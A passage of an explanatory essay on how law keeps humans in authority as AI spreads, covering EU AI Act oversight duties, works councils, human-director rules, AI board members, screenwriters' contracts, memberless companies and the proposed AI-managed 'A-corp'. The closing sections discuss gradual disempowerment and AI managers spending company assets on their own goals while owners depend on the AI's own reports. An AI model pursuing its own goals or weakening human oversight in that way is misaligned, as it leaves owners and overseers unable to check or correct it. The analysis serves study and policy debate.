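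In one of the study's examples, a woman who wants to protect a forest has no time to write to the planning authority, so she asks an AI to draft her comment, and the draft doesn't quite express her view. If thousands of people did the same, officials would receive many letters with human signatures but learn less about what the public wanted. The argument adds a plausible early stage to gradual disempowerment, in which nobody has to lose a job. But the conversation data offer it little direct support, because the risks were concentrated in personal matters and rare in the technical work people most often brought to Claude.

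### Rules for human oversight and consent

The European Union's AI Act tries to ensure that the people who oversee AI have real authority. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Another article requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Systems that filter job applicants count as high-risk. These duties were due to apply to them from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed earlier that year postponed this to 2 December 2027.

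The employer in the example could probably comply with Article 14 even if its manager still saw only five of the 500 applicants. The article sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. It therefore guarantees a human role but not a particular number of jobs, and it protects real authority only as far as regulators insist that oversight works in practice. It is stricter only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

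European data protection law already gives people some protection from decisions made solely by a machine. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks. It held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at what had determined the outcome, even though the bank had the formal right to decide. But the law protects the loan applicant, who can challenge the decision, and does not protect bank employees' jobs.

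German works councils can't veto the introduction of robots, but they have stronger rights over some software. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and to set general guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. A 2021 reform made clear that such guidelines also need agreement when AI helps to draw them up. It also made it easier for councils to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. A council could use these rights to insist that a screening system doesn't penalise career changers.

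These rights give current employees some real authority over how a system works, which may be worth more than the right to approve its results one by one. They don't protect any particular post, and they have gaps. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that an employer could let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the council's consent, partly because the employer could not see how they used it.

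### Human directors and human writers

Company law reserves a few top posts for people. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires directors to be human (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). The rule guarantees that people hold the board's formal authority, but it doesn't require them to read more than an AI's summary of the company's accounts.

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. SKAI could not carry a decision alone, since the other members are people. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies also reserves board seats for natural persons, so it is doubtful whether SKAI's vote would count if it decided a close question. The Abu Dhabi company IHC was more cautious in 2024, making its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer without a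 vote. If Aiden Insight analyses the papers for every meeting, it could still have more influence than a director with one vote in ten.

American screenwriters have focused on pay, credit and control over their own work. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, won its main terms on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, and the 2026 contract kept them. Studios can't treat an AI as a writer or its text as source material. A studio that gives a writer AI-generated text must say so, and can't use the text to reduce the writer's credit or pay. Studios can't force writers to use AI, and writers who want to use it need the studio's consent.

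These terms mainly protect the person a studio hires. Writers keep real authority over whether to use AI, but the studio still decides which scripts to film and what to change. The contract also protects some jobs by setting a minimum number of writers for many television series. Studios have another reason to employ people, because American copyright law does not protect text that has no human author. As with the dock and print agreements, whether the contract's protections last will depend partly on whether the union keeps enough bargaining power to renew them.

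### Companies without human members

All these rules assume that an organisation has people in it. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already allow a company with no people. Someone could form a limited liability company as its only member and sign an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program determines. That person could put money into the company and then give up their membership, leaving it with no members. The program would in effect own property and make contracts through the company.

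Under a model law that many states have used, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Other lawyers have replied that courts would be unlikely to read the law in a way its drafters never intended, and a legislature could close the gap by requiring every company to have a human member. Even if Bayern is right, a company without members would need customers, suppliers and a bank willing to deal with it. It would have no human staff or owners to protect, so people could influence it only from outside.

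Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems manage. They mainly want to settle who is responsible when AI agents cause harm, which is difficult because agents can copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, without which its actions would have no legal effect. The AI manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100. A public registry would let a bank or supplier check those permissions and would link every A-corp to identifiable human owners.

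They think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps whenever they take significant actions in public. That would be a large change, but it has some precedent. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through a "consensus algorithm", though people usually take part by voting.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment by building up wealth under AI control. They answer that someone will receive the profits from automation even without A-corps, quite possibly a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the money with people who lose their jobs, or with everyone. They say the remedy for other kinds of disempowerment is political, since people would still have the vote and could ban AI from critical sectors or allow only A-corps with a good record to grow large.

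The point about taxes is a good one, because a government can tax a registered company with known owners more easily than a swarm of anonymous agents. The political answer is weaker, because it relies on voters keeping their influence after the economy has stopped needing their work, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The design could also add to the pressure on owners not to intervene. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to fail and efficient ones to survive, and an owner who insisted on studying every important decision might slow a company down enough to make it fail.

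The owner's one real remaining power would be to take the company's money and close it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect that owners of profitable A-corps might let the AI managers spend some of the company's assets on the managers' own goals, as a kind of salary. An owner who could no longer follow what the company did would have to rely on the profits and the AI manager's own reports to decide whether this was a good bargain.
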